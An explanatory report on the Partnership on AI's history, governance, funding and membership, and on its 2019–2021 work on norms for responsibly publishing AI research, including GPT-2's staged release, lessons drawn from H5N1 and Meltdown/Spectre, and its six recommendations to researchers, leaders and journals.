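# The Partnership on AI and its norms for publishing and deploying AI

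## What the Partnership on AI is, who governs it and who pays for it

The Partnership on AI (the Partnership) is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco where companies, universities, civil society groups and media organisations develop guidance on artificial intelligence. Five large technology companies announced it in 2016 under the full name Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society. Its guidance covers topics such as when researchers should hold back a risky result, how publishers should label a synthetic video and what a developer should check before releasing a powerful model. Its member organisations are called partners, and its directory, *Our Partners*, listed 142 of them in mid-2026.

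Bodies of this kind, in which companies, campaigners, academics and others deliberate together, are called "multistakeholder". They have no power to make law. Instead, they produce voluntary norms, which are published expectations of conduct that carry no legal penalty. If a video company endorses a framework that asks it to label AI-made clips, then stops labelling them a year later, no regulator will fine it for breaking the framework, though its reputation with other endorsers or its customers may suffer. Voluntary norms can become binding if a legislature copies them into a statute or a large buyer writes them into its contracts. That prospect gives companies and campaigners a reason to take part while the wording can still change.

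### The launch, and who counts as a founder

On 28 September 2016 researchers from Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, met at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York to announce the partnership. In their press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the companies said they aimed to advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices for the field. They promised joint research under an open licence on subjects such as fairness, privacy, the reliability of AI systems and how people work with them. Each founder would contribute money and research resources. Academics, user groups and other outsiders would share the leadership and hold as many board seats as the companies. The partnership did not intend to lobby governments.

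DeepMind co-founder Suleyman (2016) explained the companies' reasoning in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*. He argued that AI's benefits would depend on public engagement, transparency and ethical discussion as well as on algorithms and data, so laboratories needed new ways to collaborate and be accountable for their work.

Sources differ on whether Apple was a founder because it joined after the launch. Reporting for Fortune on launch day, Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, counted five tech giants. Apple joined in January 2017 "as a founding member", having collaborated with the others since before the launch, according to a Partnership statement that month, which MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) carries in full. That May, Data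 & Society (2017), a research institute that was itself joining, named Apple as a founder.

The Partnership has counted Apple as a founding partner ever since. The Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (2018) lists Apple among six "founding for-profit Partners", counting Google and DeepMind as one. The Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the same six, and the Partnership on AI's *Funding Disclosure*, which covers one of its studies, also lists Apple as a founding partner. The Partnership therefore has six founding partners, although only five companies announced it. It dates its establishment to late 2016, but its tax return for 2024, the Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), gives 2017 as the year of formation.

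The January statement also named the first full board, whose twelve members had equal votes. Six came from the founding companies, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Francesca Rossi of IBM. The six independent members included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the economist Jason Furman, and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded its rival Anthropic.

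The Partnership opened ordinary membership on 16 May 2017. In *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*, Roman (2017) listed eight more companies, including Intel, Salesforce and Sony, and 17 nonprofits. The nonprofits included Human Rights Watch, UNICEF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and OpenAI, which then counted as a nonprofit. The Partnership announced plans for working groups on best practice, a fellowship for people at nongovernmental organisations, a prize for research papers and a series of "grand challenges". It still had no executive director. Roman thought it would be interesting to see how much influence the nonprofits would have when a recommendation conflicted with the corporate members' business interests.

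Terah Lyons, a former adviser to the chief technology officer of the United States, became the first executive director in October 2017 and stayed until January 2021. In a letter in the *Partnership on AI 2019 Annual Report*, Lyons (2020) wrote that the people who build AI have a special obligation to push for, and in the end make, changes in how they design and practise their technology. Rebecca Finlay, a board member, took over as acting director. She became chief executive in October 2021 and still held the post in 2026.

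Most of the Partnership's growth in membership came early. It had over 100 partners by the time of its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2021), and in October 2025 it reported more than 140, in 17 countries.

### How the Partnership admits partners and runs its board

Under the rules in the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, an organisation may apply to join at any time of year, and the board must approve every application. For-profit partners then make an annual charitable contribution, but nonprofit membership requires no such payment. For a period before 2021, the Partnership took no inquiries from would-be partners, according to the Partnership on AI's *Membership*.

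The bylaws require the board to have equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. Google and DeepMind share a seat, which alternates between them each year. At first the founding companies held all the corporate seats. After Finlay became chief executive, the board opened those seats to any kind of company and planned to grow to 18 directors within three years, as the Partnership on AI announced in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. The announcement guarantees a "balance" between the two sides, which is looser than the equal numbers required by the governance rules still on the Partnership's website.

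The Partnership on AI's *Our Team* listed 18 directors before some changes in August 2025. Eight work for Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. Nine come from universities, foundations and other public-interest bodies, including the ACLU, the Ford Foundation and the BBC. The last works for OpenAI. The board is evenly split between companies and public-interest bodies only if OpenAI counts as a company, but in 2017 OpenAI's director was grouped with the independent members.

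Until 2026 the chair always came from a founding company. Horvitz was the first chair, followed by Jerremy Holland, who directs AI research at Apple. In 2026 the Partnership on AI appointed Jatin Aythora, head of research and development at the BBC, as chair. It appointed Prem Natarajan of Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, who founded a nonprofit called the AI Equity Lab, as vice-chairs.

Directors oversee the Partnership's finances and approve its overall research plan and strategy, but they do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. The Partnership says this limit is meant to keep directors from dictating recommendations, including ones that do not suit the founding companies' profits. The limit protects projects already under way, but it does less for those that never made it into the research plan, because the board approves that plan.

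### How a document comes about, and for whom it speaks

The staff, who numbered 28 in 2024, are responsible for drafting. The Partnership's own descriptions suggest roughly this procedure. Within the strategy that the board has approved, the staff take up a subject and call meetings to hear from partners and outside experts. Each programme may have a steering committee of partners with expertise in the subject, which gives direction. Staff and partners then write the text together. The Partnership on AI's *About Us* uses the word "synthesized" for this step. Many people contribute views, and the staff turn them into practical guidance. After publication, the staff try to get organisations to adopt it.

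According to the *PAI annual report 2023* (2024), the Partnership on AI's work on foundation models began with a workshop that its staff held in April 2023 to start on guidance for releasing such models safely. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses.

Under its governance rules, the Partnership makes "independent determinations", to which partners "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate". At least on paper, then, no single company can strike out a recommendation it dislikes. Nor does a company's membership show that it agrees with what the Partnership has published. Organisations declare their support separately. When the Partnership released its framework for synthetic media (images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered) in February 2023, it had more than 100 partners, and ten organisations came forward as supporters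 at the launch.

### What a partner promises

The text that partners sign up to is short. The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* are eight statements that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold". In paraphrase, they undertake to:

1. seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible;
2. educate the public, listen to it and ask for its feedback;
3. support open research and discussion on what AI means for ethics, society, the economy and the law;
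4. treat AI research and development as accountable to a broad range of people with a stake in it;
5. involve the business community, so that the concerns of particular industries get a hearing;
6. work to increase the benefits of AI and deal with its difficulties;
7. regard it as important that people can understand and interpret how AI systems operate;
8. try to create a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

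Under the sixth tenet, the longest, members work to protect privacy and security, respect the interests of everyone AI may affect, keep researchers socially responsible, and make the technology robust and trustworthy. They also oppose any development or use of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. This is the closest the tenets come to a prohibition, but there is no test for whether a system violates it and no one assigned to decide.

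Partners promise to try to live up to eight broad tenets, and corporate partners also pay a yearly contribution. The tenets do not require partners to follow the Partnership's guidance. Adopting its recommendations is one optional way to take part, along with attending meetings and joining steering committees. A company could sit on a committee and decline every recommendation it produced without breaching the wording of any tenet. The tenets also include no duty to report, deadline, inspection or procedure for expelling partners.

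### The money

The Partnership is a charity under US tax law, and donors can deduct what they give. Its six founding companies provided the initial funding through multi-year grants. Since then, its money has come from corporate contributions and foundation grants, along with some rental income ($523,230 in 2024).

What the Partnership calls "primary corporate funding" is always general operating support, given as charitable contributions. A company cannot earmark its contribution for a particular project and gets no goods or services in return. These terms are meant to stop corporate funders from gaining undue influence over the agenda. In its older list of frequently asked questions, the Partnership called the same payments "membership dues". Each description is partly accurate, because the payment is legally a gift but a company that joins is expected to make it.

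The word "primary" also allows for some exceptions. In December 2024, according to the Partnership on AI's *Announcements*, the Partnership and Microsoft launched a fund to support a new group of AI experts, which is corporate support with a stated purpose, whatever its legal form.

The Partnership does not publish what companies pay to be members. The Chinese search company Baidu left in 2020 and gave the cost of membership as one of its reasons, but the Partnership declined to discuss what Baidu had been paying. In *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, written for Wired, Knight (2020) estimated that companies contribute in the low to mid six figures. The estimate is based on the Partnership's projected revenue of $8.1 million and its 23 for-profit members, which works out to about $352,000 each.

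That average is an upper estimate, because the $8.1 million was all the revenue the Partnership expected, including foundation grants as well as money from the 23 companies. If companies had supplied 53% of the total, their share in 2025, the average would be about $187,000. Actual revenue was also lower than projected. The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show $6.1 million for 2019 and $7.7 million for 2020. The 2019 figure works out to $267,000 per company even if foundations had given nothing.

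The $352,000 figure is also a poor guide to what any one company paid, because it is a ceiling on the average. A founding company with a multi-year grant may have paid much more, and a start-up much less.

The same returns allow a longer view of the finances.

| Year | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | 13.89 |
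| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | 6.59 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | 7.24 |

In its first two years, when grants from the founding companies were its main support, the Partnership took in almost $18 million and spent less than $4 million. It then ran a deficit five years in a row and used up more than half of its savings, before a better year in 2024. These sums are small compared with the founding companies' budgets. Most of the Partnership's spending is on salaries, which came to about $5.3 million of the $8.4 million it spent in 2024.

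The Partnership on AI reports that 53% of its 2025 revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. An earlier version of its governance page lists its philanthropic funders as the MacArthur, Ford, Knight and Sloan foundations, the Luminate Group and Pivotal Ventures. The Ford Foundation's *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society* lists $550,000 between August 2023 and July 2025, which is in the same range as the corporate contributions. Foundations have also sat on the board. Eric Sears of MacArthur was vice-chair for years, and the roster from before August 2025 includes a director from Ford. Funders therefore hold seats in both halves of the board, and some directors in the nonprofit half have financial ties to the organisation. It is disputed whether the equal halves and the untied gifts limit the companies' influence.

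### The Partnership in 2026

In its tenth year the Partnership runs programmes on AI safety, labour and the economy, public policy, inclusive research and design (how to involve people affected by a system in building it), and "AI and human connection". The human connection programme grew out of its earlier work on media integrity. The Partnership also has groups for philanthropy and for enterprises, meaning companies that use AI but mostly do not build it.

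According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the Partnership on AI set up two new bodies that year. One is a European steering committee, the first outside the United States, and the other is the SAIGE Council, a standing group of researchers who advise on the independence and rigour of the work. The Partnership's reports that year covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and how companies document the effects of their models after release.

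The Partnership promised early on not to lobby, and it still says it is neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation. But it now has a policy staff, and it lists among its achievements for 2025 its work on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its earlier position allowed for some of this, since it meant to be "a resource to policymakers" where it could.

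In November 2020 the Partnership introduced the well-known AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm in the real world. A separate nonprofit took over the database in 2022.

The partner list for 2025 includes most of the large American companies that train the most capable, or "frontier", models: Amazon, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also includes Apple and IBM. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Elon Musk's xAI are not partners, though they are among the companies that the Partnership's guidance on deploying frontier models most concerns. No Chinese model developer is on the list either, but Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore that works on AI safety, joined in 2025.

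Of the eight companies that joined the Partnership in May 2017, only Intel and Sony are on the 2025 membership list. Of the 17 nonprofits that were members in May 2017, 14 are still listed, if OpenAI still counts as one. The other three are the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. Access Now, a digital rights group that joined later, resigned in 2020 because it saw a shrinking role for civil society. Companies have to pay every year to stay and nonprofits do not, which may account for part of the difference, although some firms will have left for other reasons. A company can also work with the Partnership without being on the list. Salesforce is not on it, but one of its executives refers in the same annual report to "our collaboration" in the committee on enterprise AI.

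Recent members tend to be users and testers of AI more than builders. Mastercard, South Korea's AI Safety Institute (a government body that evaluates models) and Thorn (a nonprofit that works against the sexual abuse of children) joined in 2025. In 2026 the Partnership on AI added five members, including the law firm DLA Piper and MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks for AI systems.

The outputs that matter most for the publication and deployment of AI are these:

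- **2019:** ABOUT ML, a project on how to document machine learning systems, begins.
- **2019–2020:** the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest for software that spots manipulated video, runs with a steering committee from the Partnership.
- **2021:** recommendations on the responsible publication of AI research.
- **February 2023:** the framework *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*.
- **October 2023:** the *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, in a version for public comment.

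## How the Partnership came to write publication advice, 2019–2021

Once researchers publish an AI method, anyone with enough skill and computing power can reuse it. Software that clones a voice can help translate a film or let a scammer pose as a relative on the phone. AI researchers had long shared papers, code and data freely, and in 2019 they had no settled practice for handling findings that looked dangerous.

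In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), Ovadya and Whittlestone, who both contributed to the Partnership's work on the subject, described how research can help people who mean harm. A finished program lets people with no technical training do things they could not do before. Code, data or a trained model helps those who have some skill but no researchers of their own. Publicity alone can alert a fraudster to a method they would not have thought of. Precautions against these risks can conflict. If researchers stay quiet about voice cloning, they keep the idea from fraudsters, but telephone companies may do little about faked caller numbers until the public starts to worry.

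Withholding research has its own difficulties. Two papers that look harmless separately may be dangerous together. Progress often comes in small steps, with no obvious point at which to stop publishing. Some fields have goals that are themselves open to abuse, such as convincing machine dialogue. A laboratory that holds back may also fall behind its competitors. Ovadya and Whittlestone still thought careful release could reduce harm by slowing the spread of a dangerous tool, since access is very hard to revoke once given.

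### GPT-2 and a dinner in March 2019

OpenAI set off the discussion on 14 February 2019 when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses, and releasing a much smaller one as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively, according to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity. People in AI policy were mostly pleased, according to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, in which a developer puts out a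 model in steps and watches for misuse before taking the next one. It released a medium version, then a large one in August and the full model in November. By then, several researchers had reproduced the work in whole or in part. Others had released larger models since August, but OpenAI explained in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a complete test case.

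The Partnership's tenets commit its members to open research, so OpenAI's decision raised an awkward question for it. In early March, the Partnership and OpenAI, a partner since 2017, jointly held a dinner to discuss the disputed decision.

*When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, a post by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley for the Partnership that April, described the evening. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough that someone might abuse. The breakthrough consisted of a paper, code, training data and a trained model. The scenarios included video generation and software that finds security holes in other software.

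The exercise suggested that a review could usually only delay a result from becoming public, because other laboratories would probably reach it within months or years. The value of a review therefore depended on whether anyone could build defences in that time. Some guests doubted that a company could keep a large project secret even that long, given the risk of leaks. Many thought it was easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it.

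Leibowicz and colleagues also reported a survey of 20 AI researchers, which they called unscientific. Some thought openness was best in almost all cases, others thought a review before publication might be useful, and others favoured sharing within trusted groups. There was more agreement that any restrictions on openness should follow common standards, rather than each organisation designing its own.

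The Partnership writes common standards, and it took up this subject in a project called Publication Norms for Responsible AI. According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company contributed to the project, and a number of partners were already trying out processes based on it. Others were also calling for norms. In October 2019 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*.

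On its project page, the Partnership on AI treated openness as a spectrum. Researchers could choose what to release, when, to whom and on what terms. They could publish an insight without the trained model, or release code that runs on a single processor but not the version that runs on hundreds. They could wait for a fixed date, or until a rival was close to publishing similar work. To protect the credit of those who waited, the Partnership suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string computed from the file that can later prove the paper already existed.

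The same page listed ways in which well-meant caution could fail if each laboratory acted alone. A company might delay a system to work on safeguards while a competitor launched a similar one without them. A conference that requires authors to publish their data might reject a paper from a team that withheld its own. A business might also claim to be acting responsibly when it was protecting trade secrets, which is hard for an outsider to detect because the result looks the same.

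### What bird flu research suggested

The Partnership looked for guidance in fields with longer experience of dangerous findings. In December 2020 it published a case study of a dispute in biology, and two months later it published one from computer security.

The biology case concerned H5N1, a deadly bird flu that had not evolved the ability to spread easily between people. According to NTI's *Between Publishing and Perishing*, teams in the Netherlands and the United States identified mutations that could give it that ability. Richards writes in *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research* that the altered virus passed easily through the air between ferrets, the animals whose flu infections most resemble those in people. Both teams wanted to publish their results.

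The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the US government set up after the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001. The board advises on biological research that has a legitimate purpose but could also threaten public health or national security. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the two papers only if they left out details that would let someone with bad intentions repeat the experiments (Grant, *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks*). In January, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary two-month halt to work on how the virus spreads.

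At the end of February 2012 Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, announced that the government would ask the board to look again in light of new data and clarifications, according to Waters in *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*. After seeing revised manuscripts, the board concluded that they would not immediately enable misuse and reversed its position, recommending full publication. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, criticised the process in a letter to the National Institutes of Health, according to Richards in *Flu Review Criticized*.

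*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the white paper that concluded the project, encourages the AI community to explore whether it needs a similar advisory body, preferably before AI has its own equivalent of the anthrax attacks. The paper also acknowledges that the H5N1 case is weak evidence that such a body works. The board reversed its original advice, so nobody found out whether the scientists and journals would have followed it.

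The comparison with AI also fails because the NSABB is an American body, while AI research is international, so other countries would need equivalents. Even the flu papers caused concern well beyond the United States. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) lists a warning from the World Health Organization that the research could undermine an international framework for pandemic preparedness.

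The flu papers were also easier to stop, because two journals were deciding whether to print them. AI researchers often publish on preprint sites, on blogs or as open code, without asking an editor. Some developers of AI tools for biology have also "completely sidestepped" formal publication, as one scientist put it in a later National Academies report. Biologists can also refer to established safety levels for dangerous microbes, but AI researchers have not agreed on what counts as risky work. Biology had not settled what to publish either. In 2018 a journal published a method for making horsepox in the laboratory, although microbiologists warned that it could help someone recreate smallpox.

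### What the chip flaws suggested

Computer security has a more established procedure, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product privately tells its maintainers, gives them time to fix it, and only then tells the public. The Partnership on AI's *What Responsible AI Can Learn From the Race to Fix Meltdown and Spectre* (2021) examined an unusually hard test of that procedure.

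Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in computer processors. To save time, a processor carries out some instructions before it is clear whether they are needed, and the discarded work leaves traces that an attacker can use to infer passwords and other secrets. Hill, Masters and colleagues (2019) reported in *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* that the flaws exposed protected information on billions of processors. The National Academies noted in an account of the episode that hardware flaws are much harder to fix than software flaws.

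No single company could make the repair. Dozens of organisations worked on it in secret for almost six months, according to TechTarget's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown*. Early reports suggested that they had planned to go public around Microsoft's regular security update in January 2018. Outsiders began to guess what was wrong, and code demonstrating an attack appeared a few days before the planned date, so the companies had to rush out their explanations and repairs.

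Secrecy also left those outside the group no time to prepare. Intel had not told US cybersecurity officials about the flaws before the news broke. Three weeks later, representatives of cloud computing and open-source software compared experiences on a panel at a conference in Sydney. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports the organiser's remark that the panel, much like the response to the flaws, was put together at the last minute. At a security conference that summer, Google, Microsoft and Red Hat discussed how to decide whom to tell about a flaw that affects nearly everyone, according to TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process*.

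For AI, the useful part of this procedure is the warning period. Leibowicz and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a laboratory considering a delay should ask how long defenders need, and whether a few well-placed organisations could provide most of the defence. For example, a laboratory with a powerful new method for faking video might tell detection researchers about it before publishing.

But the laboratory may not know whom to warn. The Partnership on AI noted on its project page that a company such as Microsoft or Apple is usually responsible for a security flaw, whereas a convincing fake video exploits human eyesight, which no company can fix. The laboratory could warn people who build detectors, but anyone can claim to build them, and checking those claims takes work and invites accusations of favouritism. Even searching for suitable people could reveal that the dangerous method exists.

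Meltdown and Spectre resemble this problem more closely than an ordinary software bug does, because they affected so many products and had no complete remedy. They are a discouraging precedent, because coordination was difficult even though the companies knew which products were flawed and could use practised procedures.

### The consultations of 2020

The Partnership also asked researchers and the public what they wanted. With the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit research group, it held two public meetings on 13 and 20 May 2020. The institute's staff combined the contributions with their own analysis in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which made these six proposals:

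1. Create tools for publication decisions, such as benchmarks or panels of outside experts, and keep a record of papers that journals reject as too risky.
2. Allow longer papers, so that authors can include experiments that did not work.
3. Build a network of peers who assess the risks and benefits of new models from the standpoint of people in different social positions.
4. Require every paper to include a broader impact statement, a passage on its possible good and bad effects on society, as the NeurIPS conference had just begun to do.
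5. Require researchers to publish the results and social effects they expect before they start.
6. Change peer review so that riskier papers face stricter requirements.

The institute worked out the last proposal in some detail. Reviewers would have a list of possible risks, each weighted by seriousness. A reviewer would score the likelihood of each risk that applied to a paper from 0 to 5, multiply each score by the risk's weight and add up the results. A risk with a weight of 4 and a likelihood of 2 would add 8 points. If the reviewers' average total passed a set threshold, the journal could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or impose conditions.

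The institute acknowledged that the method might pass a dangerous paper as low-risk. Adding up the points also means that a reviewer who thinks of more risks will give a higher total, even if the paper is no more dangerous. The proposal does not specify the weights or threshold, and choosing them would reopen the disagreement that the scoring was meant to settle.

The report discussed objections to stricter rules in general. Such rules might push risky work into a "black market" where no one would scrutinise it, although the institute thought this unlikely because researchers need recognised publications for their careers. The institute worried more about unfair gatekeeping. Companies could use "alternative release strategies" as an excuse to suppress findings that hurt their interests, and reviewers could exaggerate the dangers of work by researchers from marginalised groups. The institute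 suggested safeguards including a public list of rejected papers, with the reasons for rejection, and a right of appeal.

The Partnership also used an online survey, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, to ask people to rate 13 possible measures on a scale from actively harmful to actively useful. The measures ranged from case studies and workshops to a campaign for risk sections in papers and lobbying for regulation of AI publication. Anyone could answer, anonymously if they wished, so the replies would have been more useful as a source of ideas than as a measure of opinion in the field. The white paper's account of its consultations mentions the Montreal meetings but not the survey.

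In 2020 the Partnership also took part in a workshop, Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research, at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The white paper lists the workshop's talks and papers among its background material.

### Where researchers disagreed

The Partnership on AI found no consensus in its consultations. Some researchers thought the social effects of their work were not their responsibility and that they should concentrate on scientific progress. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Many more agreed that good outcomes mattered but often disagreed strongly about how to achieve them and how much openness to give up.

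Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, looked for the causes of such arguments. They began with the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI. One principle is that restricting publication is prudent when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. Another is that AI research should remain open and accessible to all. A few people may value openness so highly that they reject any restriction, but Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected most of the disagreement came from differing beliefs about facts.

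People disagree about whether openness or secrecy is the greater risk. Open publication may help criminals or hostile governments, but secrecy may leave a few rich laboratories and countries in control of the technology. They also disagree about whether restriction works. If another group will soon publish the same thing, withholding it may achieve little unless the delay gives defenders time to prepare. Others partially reproduced GPT-2 within the year, which gave sceptics some support but does not show whether anyone made good use of the delay. Expectations of future AI differ too. Some people expect much more dangerous systems soon, which gives them reason to practise careful release early, even on models that pose little threat.

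This account makes the dispute look easier to resolve than a clash of values, because evidence can change beliefs about facts. But Whittlestone and Ovadya offered it as a hypothesis, and the survey after the 2019 dinner recorded researchers' preferences without testing the reasons for them. Some of the relevant facts are also hard to establish, such as how many frauds a withheld model prevented or how many discoveries it delayed.

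Whittlestone and Ovadya also pointed out that AI research was less open in practice than its reputation suggested. Few laboratories consistently published working systems, and many left out data or code needed to repeat their experiments, often for commercial or practical reasons. Laboratories were already choosing what to release, but without shared rules. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought established procedures could prevent some of the worst misuse and also make it harder for laboratories to use safety as an excuse for secrecy.

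The Partnership decided to issue advice despite the disagreement, because AI research was moving too fast for it to wait. Its white paper, published on 6 May 2021, made six recommendations to researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. The Partnership argued that considering social effects is part of a researcher's job, since society funds AI research because of the effects it may have. But it stayed close to the field's existing habits on openness. It advised publishing most research as widely as possible, and reserving measures such as redaction and staged release for rare cases in which the risks outweigh the benefits of openness.

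## The six recommendations for responsible publication

The Partnership on AI presented its white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, as a basis for further discussion and asked for feedback. The paper deals with the downstream consequences of research, meaning its eventual effects on society, usually through its application. These effects can be good, but they can also include accidents, deliberate misuse and harm from using a tool where it does not belong.

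An appendix separates downstream consequences from other parts of responsible research, because people often confuse them. Suppose a laboratory builds software that puts one person's face on another person's body in a video. If the researchers exaggerate how well it works, they fail in research integrity, which requires honest reporting and results that others can repeat. If they train it on private photographs without permission, they fail in research ethics, which covers the treatment of participants, personal data and the workers who label data. If the head of the laboratory pushes students to publish until they are exhausted, that is a problem of research culture, meaning the working environment. A downstream consequence would be a blackmailer later using the software to fake a compromising video.

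The Partnership on AI acknowledged that these categories overlap. Pressure to publish quickly, for example, wears researchers out, lowers the quality of papers and leaves less time to think about misuse. It also acknowledged that other people define the categories differently. Unclear terms had already caused confusion at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, which asked authors to discuss "broader impacts". The US National Science Foundation, which funds research, generally uses that phrase for benefits. Some people thought the conference was asking about benefits, others thought it meant only harms, and others included integrity and ethics as well.

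The distinction matters because existing ethics checks mostly do not cover downstream consequences. In the United States, institutional review boards protect the people who take part in federally funded research. A board could approve the face-swapping project after checking how the team treated its volunteers, without considering what other people might do with the software. Companies fund much AI research themselves, which puts it outside the boards' authority, and the rules exempt some research on second-hand data.

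The recommendations focus on publication, which for the Partnership included preprints, blog posts and open-source code. They largely leave out decisions about which research to fund and how to turn it into products. The Partnership addressed researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals because these groups are closest to research and peer review and can change habits and policies. These groups were also well represented in its community and had been the most active in its consultations. It hoped to address other groups in later versions.

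| | Who acts | What they do | What should come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers | Report their contribution, motivation, likely consequences and computing | A fuller paper |
| 2 | Researchers | Make discussion of consequences normal | New questions and safer designs |
| 3 | Research leaders | Review consequences earlier in a project | Changes of plan while they are still cheap |
| 4 | Research leaders | Commend people who find risks | Less fear of speaking up |
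| 5 | Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors discuss consequences | Feedback, and an effect on the paper's assessment |
| 6 | Conferences and journals | Send risky papers to separate expert review | A decision on whether and how to publish |

### What researchers should do

The Partnership recommends that researchers add three kinds of information to their papers, even if no conference requires it. They should make clear what the work contributes and why they did it. A paper on manipulating video might name film effects as a legitimate use and point to software that detects manipulated images. Without such information, readers have trouble weighing benefits against risks. The Partnership had sensitive work particularly in mind, such as papers that claimed to predict sexual orientation or trustworthiness from photographs of faces.

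Researchers should also discuss the consequences of their work. The Partnership did not expect them to foresee everything and compared the exercise to training a muscle.

The last item is the amount of computing the project used. Other scientists need this figure to repeat the work, and it gives an idea of the environmental impact. It also helps in estimating who could misuse the method, since far more criminals could copy one that trains in an afternoon on a rented machine than one that takes a month on thousands of processors.

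Practice alone may not make researchers good at discussing consequences. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) studied the NeurIPS requirement and gave several reasons why researchers might write poor statements. A single machine learning technique can have a huge range of uses, and computer scientists rarely have training in anticipating social effects. Deadlines leave little time, and employers may prefer their staff to focus on minor risks. Prunkl and colleagues also described a British experiment that required nanoscientists to list their projects' risks when applying for funding. Most listed relatively minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. The applicants who looked further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

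The second recommendation is that researchers discuss consequences throughout a project. They can hold a seminar on their own work, ask colleagues and supervisors what uses they foresee, or collaborate with people in other fields. They can also try design fiction, in which people invent a future product or story to reveal effects they might otherwise miss. These discussions don't have to produce a document, but they may lead a team to a new research question or a less risky method.

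*That's important, but* (Do and Jiang, 2023) reports interviews with 20 researchers in various branches of computer science. The researchers generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. The main barriers were the lack of a formal process and an academic system that rewards fast progress and publication. Individual researchers can organise seminars but have little power over hiring criteria, which is a reason to involve the people who run laboratories.

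### What research leaders should do

The Partnership advised leaders to start asking about consequences while a team is still forming its ideas. These reviews can range from a regular conversation to a standard approval process, with more scrutiny for work that has high-stakes uses or greatly advances the field. In one suggested format, some participants think of ways the research could do harm and others think of remedies. The Partnership also advised leaders to consult people whom the research might affect, bring a social scientist onto the team if possible, and publish what they learn about reviewing.

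The best evidence for starting early comes from papers that drew ethical objections at peer review. The ICLR conference publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of papers it rejects. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) used these records to follow papers that were rejected or withdrawn after a reviewer flagged an ethical concern. It found 446 that were later released in a new version. Of these, 217 had no changes related to the concern, 153 had mainly changes in wording, and only 76, or 17%, had changes to the methods or procedures in question. Nishi and colleagues point out that by the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have usually collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments.

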